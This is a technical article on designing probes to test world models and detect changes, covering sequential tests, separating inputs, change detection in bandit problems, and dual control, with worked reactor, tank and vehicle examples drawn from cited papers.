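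As the permitted false-alarm rate α approaches zero, the algorithm's average wait, divided by log(1/α), approaches the same limit as for an experimenter who knew the best action and bet from the start. The number of trials spent on an inferior action grows only logarithmically with the experiment's length, but the bound on that number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap in growth between the two actions. For a gap of 0.005 nats, as in the reactor with gentle pushes, one term of the bound is more than 5.7 million times a logarithm. The algorithm may do far better than its bound in practice, but the theory gives no useful guarantee for a test of a few thousand steps.

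The simulations are more encouraging. In one, a company tests several variations of a drug to find out whether any works, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. SPRUCE took on average about 44% as long as methods that tried the variations in turn or at random. In simpler tests of whether an average exceeds a threshold, its growth rate eventually matched that of a method given the best arm in advance, while methods that took the arms in turn or chose at random had growth rates barely above zero.

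These performance results assume that the outcomes at each step are independent draws from the same distribution. That is reasonable for successive patients in a drug trial, but a reactor's response depends on its current state, which earlier actions affect. Switching the controller off yields 0.4 nats at one temperature and 0.025 at another, so past trials of an action may be a poor guide to its value now. A probe can also change how revealing the next probe is, and the algorithm does not plan for that. The false-alarm guarantee can still hold when outcomes depend on earlier ones, but the bounds on the wait no longer apply. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli allow each observation to depend on the one before, but their result requires a complete list of hypotheses and a finite set of possible observations. Neither result covers a reactor with a continuous temperature and an unlisted fault.

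### Inputs that guarantee an answer

Statistical probes make a wrong conclusion unlikely. If the noise has a known limit, an engineer can sometimes rule out a wrong conclusion by using a separating input. This is a sequence of actions after which any possible record of outputs fits at most one of the listed models, for any noise and starting state within their limits.

Suppose the noise in the reactor never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. After a push d, the model allows values of x(t+1) within 0.1 of 0.3x + 0.5d, and the plant produces values within 0.1 of 0.3x + d. The two ranges can't overlap if the push is larger than 0.4, so a single push of 0.5 is enough to tell the model from the plant. With a push of 0.3 the ranges overlap, and every outcome could fall in the overlap however often the engineer repeats the test. If the noise is random, averaging the results would still make a mistake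 unlikely. The noise in the original example is unbounded, so no push there can separate the model from the plant with certainty.

Ding, Harirchi and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles*, look for the cheapest separating input. For linear models with constant offsets, over T steps, they solve

minimise J(u)

subject to: for every pair of models i and j, and for all permitted starting states, disturbances and noise, |zᵢ(k) − zⱼ(k)| ≥ ε at some step k

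Here J is the cost of the input sequence u, z is a model's output, and ε is the required separation. Further constraints keep the input and the states it controls within their limits. An input separates two models if their outputs differ by at least ε for all possible values of the uncertain quantities. Checking this requires finding the values that make the outputs most similar. Ding and colleagues replace this search with the conditions its solution must satisfy, which turns the whole task into a single mixed-integer linear program that standard software can solve.

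An earlier method required the models' outputs to differ at the same step regardless of the noise. Ding and colleagues let the step depend on the noise, which makes the probe harder to compute but much gentler.

One example is a car approaching an intersection at the same time as another car, whose driver may be inattentive, cautious or malicious. In the models, an inattentive driver keeps roughly the same speed, a cautious one brakes to stop at the intersection, and a malicious one adjusts the car's speed and position towards a collision. Both cars start 15 to 18 metres from the intersection at 6 to 9 metres per second, and the automated car measures only the other's speed. It probes by braking and watching the response. The design guarantees that the speeds under any two intentions will differ by at least 0.25 metres per second at some point.

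When Ding and colleagues minimised the probe's peak acceleration, their new method needed 1.8 metres per second squared. The earlier method needed 6.6, close to the car's braking limit of 7.85. The gentler probe took about 100 seconds to compute, compared with 3.4 for the earlier one, so an engineer would have to prepare it in advance. In a second example, the car tests whether drivers in the next lane will let it in. The earlier method made the car move sideways at the maximum permitted speed throughout, which Ding and colleagues call "very aggressive and dangerous", while the new method made shorter and slower movements.

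The guarantee depends on explicit bounds on signals, which Noom and colleagues note are often hard for engineers to state. They add that probabilistic methods generally disturb the system less because they are not designed for the worst case. Cheong and Manchester take a probabilistic approach, in which an engineer can look for either the smallest probe that reaches a required reliability or the most reliable probe within fixed limits on the input and output.

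### A rival nobody listed

All of Ding and colleagues' drivers belong to one of three types. A real driver might slow down for a turning just before the intersection, and the record could then fit the cautious model perfectly. A separating input guarantees that at most one listed model fits the record, but that model may still be false.

Some procedures can reject every model on the list, whereas choosing the most likely one always produces a winner, however badly it fits. Cheong and Manchester also describe a test that judges each model separately. It calculates how much noise the model would need to explain the data, and rejects the model if that amount is implausibly large compared with a known limit. If every model fails, the engineer learns that something is missing from the list. But this works only if somebody has made a probe for which the missing rival predicts a different outcome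 from the listed models.

In the reactor example, the engineers have now corrected the model to a = 1.2 and b = 1, and they keep the old values as the only listed rival. Nobody has noticed that the valve now jams at u = 5 and u = −5, so stronger commands have no further effect. With pushes of 0.2, the ordinary controller's commands exceed these limits less than once in a million steps. After 1,380 steps, the data will typically favour the new model over the old one by a factor of about 1,000, and the new model's prediction errors will look exactly as they should. But if an accident raises the deviation to 30, the model predicts that the controller will reduce it to 9 at the next step. The actual deviation rises to 31 and keeps rising, because the jammed valve cannot reduce deviations above 25.

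A stronger command would reveal the fault quickly. Near the target temperature, a command of u = 7 exceeds the limit by 2, so the response falls short of the prediction by 2 on average and yields 2 nats of evidence. About four such commands are enough for an alarm at 1,000 if the gambler bets on the right shortfall. The engineer doesn't need to have thought of a jammed valve, but the list of actions to try must include a command this large. Betting half the purse on a response that is too large and half on one that is too small reduces the total evidence by at most 0.7 nats.

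Spreading probes over many sizes, frequencies and states therefore protects against rivals that nobody has named, provided that they change the outcome of at least one probe enough for the bet to detect. A wider spread gives each action fewer trials and lengthens the wait to detect any particular error. It can also leave gaps. For example, commands of 1, 3 and 5 would all miss the jammed valve. To draw conclusions about commands between or beyond those tested, the engineer has to assume that the model's error changes gradually. If the error changes by at most 0.2 per unit of u, and is no more than 0.1 at tested levels one unit apart, then it is at most 0.2 between them. The jammed valve breaks that assumption, since the error grows by a full unit for each unit of u beyond the valve's limit.

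## Repeated probing to catch changes after deployment

A probe only tests the plant's condition at the time. Suppose the reactor's valve worked when the engineers deployed their corrected model, and jammed a month later. A command of 7 on the first day would have produced the response the model predicted, but that result could not reveal the later jam. Engineers have to keep testing a model for as long as they rely on it, even if it passed every test at deployment.

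Old evidence can delay the discovery of a change. With the original reactor model, pushes of 0.2 and an e-process that bets on the rival, the log of the purse falls by about 0.005 nats a step while the model is true. After 10,000 steps it is about −50. If the plant then changes to match the rival, the log has to regain those 50 nats before it can rise to the alarm level of 6.9. Reaching the alarm level therefore takes about 11,400 steps, instead of the 1,380 it would take from a log of zero.

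Engineers avoid this problem with a CuSum (cumulative sum) statistic, which adds up the same evidence but resets to zero whenever the total falls below zero. In this example, it raises an alarm about 1,200 steps after the change on average, however long the model was right beforehand. But because it keeps resetting, it will eventually give a false alarm, in this case about once every 220,000 steps.

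### Why a good learner notices late

Many systems learn from experience which action yields the highest reward. In the simplest version, the bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a noisy reward, and its choices don't affect later steps. Its world model is just a list of average rewards. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. To keep regret low, the learner must soon stop taking inferior actions.

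Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* why most good learners are slow to detect changes. These learners take an inferior action only about log(T) times in a run of T steps. A change detector also needs about log(T) fresh outcomes, so collecting them from a rarely taken action can take time proportional to T.

For example, suppose a learner takes an inferior action 10 log(t) times in its first t steps. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, it takes the action 23 times. Collecting another 20 outcomes would take until about step 740,000. If the action has become the best one, an early good result may prompt the learner to try it more often. If the action has become worse, the learner has even less reason to try it, and an operator who keeps it for emergencies could fail to discover the change until an emergency occurs.

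The remedy is forced exploration on a schedule that the learner can't override. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli could let their forced steps become less and less frequent because the true hypothesis never changed. On their schedule, the next forced step after one at step 100,000 would come at step 150,000, so a change just after the first could stay hidden until the second. To catch changes promptly, an operator has to keep the gaps between forced steps short.

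### Detecting a change when the observer chooses the actions

Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, set out the problem formally. At an unknown step ν, the distribution of outcomes changes from f₀(y | a) to f_θ(y | a), where a is the action and θ is the form of the change. The observer picks each action based on past outcomes and raises an alarm at some step τ. Two quantities measure performance:

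mean time to false alarm = E[τ], if no change ever happens

detection delay = the largest value, over all ν and all histories before ν, of E[τ − ν + 1 | history], counting the delay as zero if the alarm came earlier

If the mean time to false alarm must be at least γ, then for large γ no procedure can have a detection delay much below log(γ)/I, where I is the highest evidence rate of any action. If the best action yields 0.1 nats per step and the operator accepts one false alarm per million steps, the minimum delay is about 138 steps. Accepting only one per billion raises it to about 207.

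To get close to this limit, the observer has to find the most informative action, which depends on the unknown form of the change. As with Chernoff's rule, always taking the action that looks best under the current estimate can fail if that estimate is wrong. Suppose one of ten sensors starts to behave differently and the observer can read only one sensor at a time. Sensor 1 gives the same readings whether the change is in sensor 2 or sensor 3, so the observer can't learn which of those two to read by repeatedly reading sensor 1. The observer therefore has to choose some actions at random.

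The detector in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the most informative action given its current estimate. In a simulation with ten locations, it needed 112 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 306 for purely random choices and 30 for an observer who knew the form of the change in advance. With 25 locations, the figures were 253, 764 and 31.

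They also prove that the delay is within a constant factor of the best possible when false alarms are rare. Veeravalli and colleagues point out that this factor exceeds 160, and they object to the false-alarm criterion, which limits only the probability of an alarm before some fixed step. A detector could meet it by never raising an alarm before that step and always raising one then, with no delay for any later change. Finally, keeping ε constant slows detection. If a tenth of the actions are always random, detection takes roughly 11% longer than necessary.

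Veeravalli and colleagues propose a procedure that estimates the form of the change from only the last w outcomes, so that a long uneventful period can't bias the estimate. It takes q random actions in each window of w steps. The probability of a wrong estimate after the change is at most (K − 1)ρ^q, where K is the number of possible forms and ρ is a number below 1 that measures how alike they look under random actions. With K = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the bound is 10% for 20 random actions and 0.1% for 40. As the operator demands fewer false alarms, w can grow faster than q. The share of random actions then shrinks towards zero, although every window still contains some, and the detection delay approaches the theoretical minimum.

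### Detection Augmented Learning

These detectors start with a finite list of possible changes and the distribution of outcomes when nothing has changed. Their only task is to detect a change. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider a system that must also perform another task and has no list of possible changes. Their method, DAL, combines a learner designed for an unchanging world with a change detector and a schedule of forced probes.

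DAL works in cycles of N/α steps, where N is the number of chosen probes and α is the probing frequency. It begins each cycle by taking each probe once, and stores each probe's outcomes in a separate history. The learner then runs undisturbed for the rest of the cycle and never receives the probe outcomes. If the detector finds a shift in the average of any history, DAL clears all the histories, restarts the learner from scratch and raises α slightly.

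One of its detectors is the generalized likelihood ratio test. It tries every way of splitting a history of n outcomes into the first k and the remaining n − k. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², it calculates for each split

k(n − k)/n × (m₁ − m₂)² / (2σ²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two parts. It raises an alarm if the largest result exceeds a threshold, which in the experiments was log(n^1.5 √T). The test needs to know the noise level, but not the old average or the new one.

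Suppose a run lasts 50,000 steps and the detector has 50 outcomes of a probe from before a change. If the change shifts the average outcome by one standard deviation of the noise, the detector needs about 49 more outcomes to detect it. If the shift is twice as large, it needs about 7. With 500 outcomes from before the change, it would detect the smaller shift after about 32 more.

### Choosing what to monitor

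The N probes form a covering set, which means the actions are chosen so that any change large enough to count alters the average of at least one monitored history. The number of probes needed depends on how the outcomes of different actions are related.

| Outcomes | Probes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of d features of the action | At most d | 100 actions with 10 features: 10 probes |
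| Smooth function of d settings, each from 0 to 1 | (M + 1)^d | M = 10: 11 probes for one setting, 121 for two |
| Any K of d items, with each item's outcome visible | d/K, rounded up | 3 of 12 items: 4 probes |
| Any K of d items, with only the total visible | At most d | 3 of 8 items: 8 probes |

In the linear case, the engineer monitors actions whose features are linearly independent and span those of all the others. If the weights change but none of the monitored averages move, then no other action's average has moved either. However, the monitored averages may move too little to notice, even when another action's average moves much more. For example, the actions (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) span every action with two features. If the second weight rises by 1, the average of (1, 0) stays the same and that of (1, 0.01) rises by only 0.01, while the average of (0, 1) rises by 1.

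For smooth functions, suppose the average outcome differs by at most L per unit of distance between actions, and only shifts of at least s matter. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that a regular grid with M = 2L/s, rounded up, is enough to catch such a shift. The old and new functions can each vary by at most s/4 between the point of greatest shift and the nearest probe, so the average at that probe shifts by at least s/2. The table's figures are for L = 1 and s = 0.2. With five settings, the same precision would take 161,051 probes.

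An engineer could apply this rule to the jammed valve. Near the target temperature, the valve's effect changes by at most one unit per unit of command. If only errors of 2 or more matter, 15 probes at whole-number commands from −7 to 7 are enough. The jam would shift the average response by 1 at commands of ±6 and by 2 at ±7. The probes would miss a fault that affects only commands outside this range.

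### What the guarantee requires

Let S be the number of periods between changes, R(n) the learner's regret after n steps in an unchanging world, and Δ the largest possible loss in one step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DAL's regret over T steps is at most of order

S × R(T/S) + Δ√(NST)

The first term is what the learner would lose if someone restarted it at the right moments. The second is the loss from probing and late detection. For a learner whose regret grows as √T, a run with nine periods has about three times the regret of a run with one.

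The proof assumes that changes are abrupt and that, between changes, outcomes are independent from step to step. Each change must shift at least one monitored average by some minimum amount. The changes must also be far enough apart for the detector to collect enough outcomes before and after each one.

That last condition is very strict. The theorem sets the probing frequency at α = √(kN)/(2√T log²T), where k is 1 at the start and rises by 1 with each alarm. With ten probes, natural logarithms and a run of 50,000 steps, the first cycle would last about 166,000 steps, more than three times the whole run. Collecting 100 outcomes of each probe before the first alarm would require a run of about 200 billion steps.

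The main experiments used runs of 50,000 steps. In the settings with a finite number of actions, they avoided this difficulty by also giving the detector the learner's own outcomes, a version the theorem doesn't cover. In most of these settings, the schedule would have added little more than one outcome per probe after each restart, so the results mainly support detection and restarting and provide little evidence about forced exploration.

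The experiments by Gerogiannis and colleagues are good evidence for detection and restarting. On 11 simulated benchmarks with an average of about 660, 76 or 9 abrupt changes, they report lower regret for their method, DAL, than for any competing method. The advantage was largest when changes were rare. On nine real datasets, including stock prices, advertising clicks and sensor readings, DAL was the best or close to it.

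The experiments also tested gradual drift, which the theorem excludes. They compared DAL with WeightUCB, which gives older outcomes less weight and was given the true amount of drift. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one setting and 3.4 times in another. With faster drift, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three settings, probably because the DAL learner's estimates were out of date before the detector had enough evidence to restart the learner.

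### Is forced exploration necessary?

The most direct test comes from DAL's 2025 predecessor, in which Huang and colleagues showed that detection itself makes a large difference. In simulations with five actions and about 10 changes in 100,000 steps, a standard learner had an average regret of 8,541. Adding a detector, restarts and a small amount of forced exploration reduced this to 972. In the same study, halving the rate of forced exploration improved performance, which suggested that the best rate might be zero.

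They then compared the halved rate with no forced exploration in runs of 10 million steps, with an average of 126 changes.

| | With forced exploration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 121.8 | 120.9 |
| Average delay (steps) | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Regret (mean ± standard deviation) | 20,729 ± 3,531 | 22,260 ± 6,533 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that forced exploration helps in long runs. The evidence is weak, because there were only 20 runs of each kind and the difference in average regret is smaller than its standard error of about 1,660. The wider spread in regret without forced exploration is more suggestive, because it would fit a pattern in which most runs go well but a few miss a change and then lose a lot of reward.

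Detection was nearly identical, probably because the detector also saw the learner's own outcomes, and a change in the learner's favourite action shows up in those outcomes without any probe. Forced exploration matters most when a change affects only neglected actions, and averages over random changes can hide how the system handles those cases. The delays also include only the changes that the detector caught. In the harshest simulations, where changes came every 32 steps on average, the average delay was again about 25 steps, but the detectors caught fewer than 6% of the changes.

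Regret also doesn't fully measure whether a world model is still right, because it counts only the reward lost on actions the system takes. If the outcome of an emergency action gets worse, regret doesn't rise until someone needs the action. An operator who relies on the model's predictions for such actions has a stronger reason to probe them than these results suggest.

### Fixed rotation or learned choice

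The simplest schedule takes the probes in rotation, which is wasteful if a change has a large effect on only a few of them. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, simulated ten data streams, of which the observer could read one at a time. The change shifted the averages of two streams by 0.1 and that of a third by 1, with noise of variance 1 in the Gaussian case. Each reading of the third stream yields 0.5 nats of evidence, so an observer needs about 28 readings of it to reach an alarm level of 13.8 nats. That takes about 28 steps if the observer reads only that stream and about 280 in rotation. An observer who reads only one of the weakly affected streams would need about 2,800 steps.

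Like SPRUCE, the algorithm of Huang and colleagues favours the streams that have yielded the most evidence per reading. But it discards those scores at short intervals, because otherwise it would settle on one stream before the change and rarely try the others. Huang and colleagues prove that the detection delay approaches the theoretical minimum if the distributions before and after the change are known. In their simulations, the algorithm detected changes faster than rotating through the streams did, and slightly faster than the procedure of Veeravalli and colleagues. When the distributions are unknown, the only support comes from simulations, in which learning which streams to read was again better than rotation.

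Gerogiannis and colleagues added a similar rule to DAL and tested it with a detector that used only data from the probes. Each block of 15 probing steps used all ten probes once, then repeated those with the strongest or most variable signs of change in the other five steps. In runs of 50,000 steps, the average detection delay fell from 1,624 to 1,030 steps, but regret was almost the same. In runs of a million steps, the delay fell from 7,482 to 3,288 steps and regret fell by 13%. The learned rule also caught slightly more changes (13.9 of 15.7, compared with 13.1), so the shorter delays did not come from missing the difficult ones. There were only 10 to 15 runs at each length.

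Running every probe at least once in each block is sensible. Learned probe selection speeds up the confirmation of a change once there is some evidence of it, but a probe that the system never runs can't provide that evidence.

### From bandits to systems with memory

In the reactor, unlike in a bandit, a push also changes the temperature at which the next step starts, which limits how much of the theory an engineer can use.

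The false-alarm guarantee for CuSum carries over, as does the one for the e-process. Veeravalli and colleagues assume that outcomes depend on the past only through the choice of action, so their results on delay don't carry over as easily.

DAL's detector needs an input other than the raw outcomes, because they depend on the reactor's current temperature. If the controller switches off for one step, the original reactor model predicts an average next deviation of 1.5 when the current deviation is 2, and 0.375 when it is 0.5. A detector that monitored the raw outcomes could mistake an ordinary change in temperature for a change in the plant. The engineer can instead monitor the prediction errors, which average zero in every state as long as the model is correct.

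A covering set must then include states as well as actions. This is manageable for a linear plant like the reactor, where two state-action pairs are enough, such as x = 1 with u = 0 and x = 1 with u = −0.9, because neither pair is a multiple of the other. Revisiting such a set in every window is a form of persistent excitation. For a smooth nonlinear plant with five state variables and one input, a grid with 11 levels of each would have about 1.8 million points, and the operator may have no safe way to reach many of them.

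DAL also relies on the learner being able to pause during a probe and resume as if nothing had happened. The reactor nearly meets this requirement, because the effect of a push falls below 3% after three steps. In a furnace that takes hours to settle, the learner would resume in a state the probe had disturbed, and the effects of successive probes could overlap.

Restarting is the hardest part to transfer from bandits to physical plants. A bandit learner that discards everything it has learned takes some poor actions while it relearns, but the loss from each is bounded. If a reactor's controller did the same, the temperature could rise out of control before the controller had relearned how to stabilise it. The engineer therefore needs a controller that can keep the plant stable while the model is refitted.

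## Dual control: probing as part of optimal control

In the methods described so far, an engineer adds probes to a controller designed without them. Dual control makes probing part of the control problem. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the idea in 1960. He pointed out that an action changes both the system's state and what the controller will know later, so an optimal controller should account for both effects.

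*Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Heirung, Paulson and colleagues, 2018) defines a system as neutral if its inputs can't change how uncertain the controller is. A linear system with known parameters and Gaussian noise is neutral. The controller may be unsure of the system's state, but no input would reduce that uncertainty more than another. If the strength of the input's effect is unknown, a large input reveals more about it than a small one, and an input of zero reveals nothing.

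### The Bellman equation over beliefs

A belief, in this field, is a probability distribution over everything the controller doesn't know, given all the data so far. Heirung and colleagues call it the hyperstate. If ξ is the current belief, the optimal controller solves the Bellman equation

V_t(ξ) = min over u of E[c(x, u) + V_{t+1}(ξ′) | ξ]

Here c(x, u) is the cost of taking action u in state x at the present step, V_t(ξ) is the lowest expected cost from step t to the end, and ξ′ is the belief after the controller acts and updates on the next observation by Bayes' rule. The first term contains the action's direct effect. The second includes its effect on knowledge, because a more precise ξ′ allows better actions later and so lowers V_{t+1} on average. The equation has no separate term for probing, but its solution includes a probe whenever the expected reduction in later cost is larger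 than the cost of the probe now.

The standard example is a tank whose level y differs from its target and whose pump has an unknown strength b:

y(t+1) = y(t) + b u(t) + noise

The noise has variance σ², and the belief about b is a normal distribution with mean m and variance P. After a push u, the new variance is

P′ = σ²P / (σ² + u²P)

and the mean moves by uP/(σ² + u²P) times the prediction error. Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, shows that y, m and P summarise the whole history, and that rescaling leaves only two numbers, y/σ and m/√P. A computer can then work backwards from the last step on a grid of 128 by 128 points. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the dual control law for this system.

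Very few other systems are this simple. In the reactor with unknown a and b, the belief consists of six numbers: the temperature, two means, two variances and a covariance. A grid with 128 values for each number would have more than four trillion points. For a linear system with five state variables, one input and 30 unknown parameters, a general Gaussian belief takes 500 numbers to describe. At every grid point, the computer also has to average over all possible next observations and search over all actions. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show that these averages generally cannot be written in closed form, even for a one-variable linear system with two steps left.

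### Caution

With one step left, the expected squared deviation of the tank is

(y + mu)² + Pu² + σ²

The middle term is the risk from not knowing b. A certainty-equivalent controller treats its estimate as exact, so it ignores this term and chooses u = −y/m. A cautious controller minimises the whole expression and chooses u = −my/(m² + P).

Suppose y = 2, m = 0.5, P = 1 and the noise has variance 1. The certainty-equivalent push is −4, which gives an expected squared deviation of 17, compared with 5 for doing nothing. The cautious push is −0.8, which lowers the expected value to 4.2. But the certainty-equivalent push would reduce the variance of b from 1 to 0.06, while the cautious push would reduce it only to 0.61.

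The more uncertain the pump's strength is, the less a cautious controller does about it:

| Variance of b | Cautious push | Variance removed by the next observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.86 | 45% |
| 1 | −0.80 | 39% |
| 10 | −0.10 | 9% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1% |

Klenske and Hennig describe the limiting case, in which the controller neither acts nor learns. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. In the tank, it is permanent if m is exactly zero, because the cautious push is then zero at every level, so m and P never change. Meanwhile, the noise carries the level further from its target. If m is only close to zero, the pushes grow as the level moves away from its target, and learning usually resumes.

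The problem is worse when the pump's strength drifts, because the uncertainty keeps returning. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2025) states that cautious controllers suit systems whose parameters are nearly constant, but not systems whose parameters vary with time. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) reports that, on a tank-like system with varying input strength, a computed approximation of the dual controller performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers.

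### When looking further ahead calls for a larger push

When the tank has m = 0, P = 1, noise of variance 1 and a deviation of 3, the best push with one step left is zero, because either direction is equally likely to help. With two steps left, doing nothing leads to expected squared deviations of 10 and then 11, a total of 21. A push of 1.2 in either direction raises the first to 11.5 but lowers the second to 7, because the controller can use the tank's response to choose the second push. This reduces the total to 18.5. Klenske and Hennig found the same pattern by simulation in their example, where the expected cost was lowest at inputs on either side of zero.

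Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, published optimal first actions for seven versions of a similar two-step problem, using 10,000 simulated runs for each action tried. The system starts at x = 0 and follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + c + noise, where only b is unknown. They compared the optimum with several simpler rules, including a cautious rule that accounts for present uncertainty but not for future learning.

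| Case | Cautious first push | Optimal first push | Cost, cautious | Cost, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: pushes are expensive | 1.71 | 1.63 | 17.24 | 17.23 |
| III: more noise | 2.69 | 2.85 | 14.55 | 14.54 |
| IV: estimate of b is zero | 0 | 1.67 | 24.10 | 17.60 |
| VII: first deviation costs nothing | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.633 | 0.605 |

In Case IV, a = 0.7, c = 3.5, the noise has variance 0.2, and b has mean 0 and variance 0.5. The optimal push of 1.67 raises the cost of the first step by about 1.0 and lowers the cost of the second by about 7.5. It also reduces the variance of b to about 0.06.

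Anticipating what the controller would learn made little difference elsewhere, saving less than half a percent in five of the seven cases. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon and to accidental learning, since a controller that pushes for ordinary reasons also learns how strong its pushes are. A probe is most valuable when ordinary control wouldn't push at all, as in Case IV.

Heirung and colleagues mapped the benefit of active learning for a controller choosing between two models, one stable with a weak input and the other unstable with a strong one. Active learning had no value when the controller was certain which model was true, and little value near the target, where mistakes do little harm. It was most valuable far from the target when the two models were about equally likely. Even an uncertain controller may gain nothing from learning more. *Dual Effect and Certainty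 Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) shows that a certainty-equivalent action can be optimal even if the input affects what the controller learns, provided the expected future cost doesn't depend on that input.

### Practical approximations

The simplest approximation is to add an exploration bonus, which rewards learning, to the cost of a single step. One version in Ritschel's lecture adds ρ times the future variance of b, with the weight ρ chosen by the engineer. For the tank with m = 0, P = 1 and noise of variance 1, the controller then makes no push if ρ is 1 or less and a push of size 1 if ρ is 4, regardless of the tank's level. The optimal push over two steps is about 1.2 when the deviation is 3 and about 0.3 when it is zero. No fixed weight gives both answers, because the bonus values information equally at every level, while the true value of information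 depends on how the controller would use it. Ritschel also lists cruder remedies, such as a minimum size for every push or a limit on how uncertain the estimate may become.

Scenario trees keep more of the Bellman equation. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) splits the planning horizon into two parts. In the first, the controller samples possible parameters and noise values, and updates the belief along each branch as if it had observed that outcome. A plan can therefore include one response if the pump turns out to be strong and another if it turns out to be weak. In the second part, the controller freezes each branch's estimate and plans a fixed sequence of actions. The first part has to be short, since ten samples at each step produce 1,000 branches after three steps and 100,000 after five. *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems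 with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty* (Arcari, Hewing and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to several candidate models, so the controller looks for actions that tell the candidates apart while it learns their parameters.

An ordinary model predictive controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, applies the first action, and then plans again from the new state. A dual model predictive controller also acts to improve its model. Implicit methods do this by anticipating future learning in a scenario tree, while explicit methods add a bonus, constraint or probing signal. Heirung and colleagues note that explicit methods are hard to tune and can probe when it isn't worthwhile, while implicit methods mostly avoid this but need more computation.

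Heirung and colleagues illustrate the explicit approach with a simulated chemical reactor whose reaction constant suddenly drops by 10%. With an unchanged model, the controller let the concentration fall well below its permitted minimum. Switching the controller off for 90 seconds to run an experiment gave an estimate within 2.4% of the true constant, but by then the reactor had drifted too far for the controller to recover fully. A third controller learned from ordinary data, but it learned slowly and the concentration again fell below the minimum. The fourth added small steps to the flow whenever the prediction error exceeded a threshold. They present this as a way to reduce the loss of performance. The trigger wouldn't work for the false reactor model in the first section, because that model's prediction errors looked normal throughout.

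### A recent test

In *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties*, Baltussen, Heemels and Katriniok (2025) simulated a weight on a spring that softens as it stretches. The controller's basic model had a spring of constant stiffness, so the controller had to learn the difference while moving the weight. The target was 1 metre at first and 1.095 metres after five seconds, close to a limit at 1.1 metres. The controller represented the force missing from its basic model with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions at each point.

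The active version of the controller looked for positions where this uncertainty was high, but only as long as the planned cost stayed within a budget. Each of its plans included a backup sequence of actions that would respect the limits under the worst assumed disturbance.

| Controller | Error at 5 s | Error at 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.74% | 0.48% |
| Active learning, worst-case limits on the whole plan | 3.16% | 3.53% |
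| Passive learning with a backup plan | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Active learning with a backup plan | 0.19% | 0.13% |

Learning helped a lot, but active learning was no better than passive. The unknown force depended only on position, and reaching the target moved the weight through most of the relevant positions, so ordinary control probably provided enough data. Baltussen and colleagues expect active learning to do better in more complex problems, but this simulation provides no evidence of that. The simulation also had no random disturbance. The active controller took an average of 0.295 seconds to compute an action that it needed every 0.1 seconds, so it would have to be about three times faster to run on the real device.

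### The argument that no further tests are needed

A supporter of dual control could argue that an optimal dual controller already does all the testing worth doing. Solving the Bellman equation gives the policy with the lowest expected cost among all policies, including those with scheduled probes. Adding a probe to the optimal policy therefore can't reduce the expected cost, and will usually increase it. Heirung and colleagues make a related point about their two-model example, in which the benefit of active learning is never negative because the controller probes only when it expects a gain.

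The mathematics is sound, but the expected cost depends on the prior (the belief before any data), the horizon, and the cost function the engineer specified. The argument also applies only to the exact solution, which almost no real controller computes.

The planning horizon matters because a test makes control worse before its benefits arrive. The tank controller with m = 0 makes no push if it plans one step ahead, but a sizeable one if it plans two. A model predictive controller that plans 20 steps ahead ignores a discovery that would improve control only after 200 steps, unless the engineer adds a term for it.

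### The agent that stops exploring

Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, can end exploration permanently. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never giving a reward, and spreads the other half over all possible values of i, with 1/4 on i = 0. Each step's reward has 0.9 times the weight of the previous step's.

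Always taking the safe action has a value of 0.5, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. Trying the risky action once at the start, and staying with it if it pays, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should explore. Now suppose that it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

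(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent goes back to the safe action, which tells it nothing about the risky one, so its belief stays the same and it never tries again. If the risky action starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of its life.

The agent has made no mistake by its own standards. It gave the truth a positive probability from the start, updated correctly, and judged the remaining 1% chance too small to justify the loss. A more patient agent might keep trying for longer, since the bound above no longer rules out another try once the discount factor exceeds about 0.99. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable because they also prove that agents that never stop exploring face dangers too.

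Economists had found the same effect much earlier. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, Michael Rothschild (1974) studied a shop that chooses between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. He showed that a shop that experiments optimally has a positive probability of settling on the worse price forever.

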